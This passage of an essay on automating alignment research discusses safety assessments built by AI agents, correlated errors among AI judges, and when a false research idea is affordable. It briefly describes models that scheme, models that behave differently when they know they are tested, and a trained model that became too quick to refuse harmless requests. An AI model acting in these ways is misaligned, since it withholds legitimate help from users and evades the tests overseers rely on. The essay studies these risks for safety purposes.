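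Collman's other objection is that the history of science contains many bad-looking ideas that solved some important problem, but alignment researchers have to solve a particular one. An alignment program that produced something as useful to medicine as Berger's EEG would have failed at its purpose. A funder of alignment research should therefore count a by-product only if it helps with alignment, which makes *b* in the earlier inequality smaller. A new way to detect deception would still count. So would the complete records of failed attempts that agents leave behind, which Wen and colleagues hope will save later researchers from repeating the same failures.

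Another reader of Shimi's essay wanted a few people to try to prove that alignment is impossible, as Kurt Gödel proved that the hope of a complete and consistent mathematics could not be met. Kitcher's argument for having some people work on the unpopular side of a question applies here. Even a failed attempt might show which assumptions a solution needs.

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks the field has a different fault: it drifts towards easy problems. Suppose one newcomer works on eliciting latent knowledge, realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Another works on a more tractable problem, gets modest results, and wins another grant. After several years most of the field consists of people like the second newcomer, whether or not their problems matter. Others reply that tractable work can lead to the hard problems, as with language models, which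 many experts once dismissed as shallow pattern matching.

Automation could make this drift worse, because agents improve fastest on problems with a score. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed. But Wen and colleagues see automation as a remedy, because if agents take over the well-specified problems, people will have more time for the vague and risky ones that need human judgment. That depends on whether employers and funders let researchers spend the time on those problems.

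### When a deployment is the test

Nearly all nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that an ether carried light waves, but the error did little damage. An experiment in 1887 failed to detect the ether, and after Einstein's theory of 1905 physicists gave it up. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses this case to show that science can survive bad judgment when later tests expose the mistakes.

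Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment lacks a safe version of this process. If a developer wrongly concludes that a very capable model is safe, the first clear evidence of the mistake may come after the model is in use, when it could already be doing serious harm.

They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps decide whether the next one is safe. This produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim). Even if the agents are honest, the assessment depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one.

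People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

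Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic about part of the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he thinks much of alignment research is ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Both Anthropic experiments fit that description. But a commenter on the essay points out that research on making AI more capable has simpler final measures than alignment research does, such as revenue, and can usually recover from a failure.

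### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is careful. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may reach the wrong conclusion.

Studies of AI judges suggest how much this could matter. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much evidence as

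n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones even when they all agree. At that correlation, no number of extra judges would be worth more than five. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 questions. Independent judges would have produced less than one such case.

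Using different models helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges still shared errors across model families and prompt styles, although two judges that differed only in their training seed shared more errors than different models usually did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

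The judges were answering short questions, so these figures may not apply to whole research papers, but they can illustrate what is at stake. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is scheming, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming.

| What the ten papers are worth | Chance of scheming that remains |
|---|---|
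| Ten independent papers | 0.02% |
| 3.5 independent papers | 2% |
| One paper | 11% |

An assessor who wrongly treats the papers as independent could therefore underestimate the risk several hundred times over.

One reader of the LessWrong summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expects people to be more careful than this. The reader thinks people will know that some AI-generated work is bad and give all of it less weight, so the main effect will be wasted effort, with millions of AI papers worth only thousands of human ones. This is plausible, but when papers share an assumption, the discount has to apply to them as a group, not to each one separately. If the assessor in the example gives every paper half its normal weight, the estimated risk is still only 0.8 per cent, when it should be 11 per cent.

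Human researchers share assumptions too, as physicists did when they believed in the ether. Whether the researchers are people or agents, an assessor can at least list which papers depend on which theories, data sets and models. Another reader of the summary has been building software for this. If three projects use the same data set, the software shows that a flaw in the data would undermine all three.

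### Where a wrong program is affordable

A wrong alignment program is therefore tolerable if its failure will show before deployment, but dangerous if people use its conclusions in a safety assessment without a test that would reveal the failure. The same idea can be either, depending on how people use it.

Suppose a team believes that a certain pattern appears inside a model whenever it lies. If agents test this on small models trained to lie and find that it's false, the team has lost a few hours of computing. But if a developer releases a powerful model because the pattern was absent, the same false belief could be disastrous. In Laudan's terms, the team was pursuing the idea and the developer accepted it.

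By the inequality and figures in the discussion of fleets, an idea needed only a 0.25 per cent chance of being true to be worth testing if mistakes were harmless. Suppose instead that accepting a false idea does a thousand times as much harm as accepting a true one does good, and that every idea that passes the test goes straight into the assessment. The threshold then rises to 98 per cent. Requiring an independent repeat of the test lowers it to about 80 per cent, but a repeat by a copy of the same model that makes the same mistakes leaves it at 98 per cent. The agents can therefore go on testing very unlikely ideas only if passing the test is not enough for acceptance.

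A wide search also makes passing the test that guides it weaker evidence that a method works. If agents try 150 useless methods and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, seven or eight will pass on average. Chen and colleagues saw a hint of this problem on deception, where the winning method did no better in simulated conversations than a method from the middle of the leaderboard. They could see this because they had not used those conversations to choose the leaders. An assessor likewise needs tests that were not used in the search.

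False ideas do less damage when they are reasons to doubt that a model is safe. A false argument for safety can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while a false argument that a model is dangerous usually leads to more testing and a delay. So assessors can consider far-fetched objections while excluding far-fetched reassurance. This works only up to a point, because delays have drawbacks and assessors who receive hundreds of false alarms may stop reading them.

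Outside critics may be especially useful here. A reader of the LessWrong summary compares safety assessments to the models banks used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. The banks estimated how often loans would fail together using data from years when house prices had only risen. The calculations were reasonable on the assumption that prices would keep rising, but the people using them had little reason to question that assumption.

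### Choosing what to study, and how fast

A serious objection to this division is that exploration is less safe than it looks, because someone has to choose what to explore. Bowkis and colleagues count this choice as a hard-to-supervise task. A neglected question, unlike a failed experiment, leaves no record. A thousand agents could test thousands of methods for ten known failures and miss an eleventh, and the amount of research might make the developer more confident.

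This weakens the division but doesn't overturn it. A neglected question becomes dangerous when an assessor treats the absence of bad news as good news, so an assessment should also state which failures nobody has looked for. Nobody can reliably rank the different research directions, which is also a reason to keep several going. Collman's warning still applies, so each direction needs some account of how it would help with alignment.

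We also don't know how often failures will show up before deployment. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on all ten problems at once with a larger model, the highest-scoring submission scored 48 and the best acceptable one scored 22. The higher-scoring model had become too quick to refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues caught this because they had decided beforehand to measure it, but they acknowledge that they could have missed other side effects.

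People can learn to catch more kinds of failure. An engineer who tests physical AI systems argued in reply to Bowkis and colleagues that many hard judgments become ordinary checks once someone has found a concrete failure. The engineer considers the hardest remaining problem to be a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it. A wrong research program that leaves behind a good new test could therefore make later mistakes tolerable, because people could catch them. Such tests may be the most valuable kind of by-product of alignment research.

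Time may be too short for any of this. Carlsmith thinks that if AI advances quickly, a huge amount of alignment work may have to happen very fast, and human researchers are slow and scarce. A deadline counts against programs like Berger's, which took decades to produce anything useful. But it doesn't justify putting all the agents on the leading approach, which would only fail sooner if Shimi was right that no current proposal deserves a bet.

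Agents can shorten some research programs but not others. In the August experiment, an attempt took about half an hour of training, so a team could be wrong more than a hundred times in two days. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when an AI system has been working on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. If a run takes three days and each attempt depends on the last, a team gets about ten attempts in a month, however many agents it has. It can test different ideas in parallel, but it will have far fewer chances to correct a mistake before the developer has to decide.
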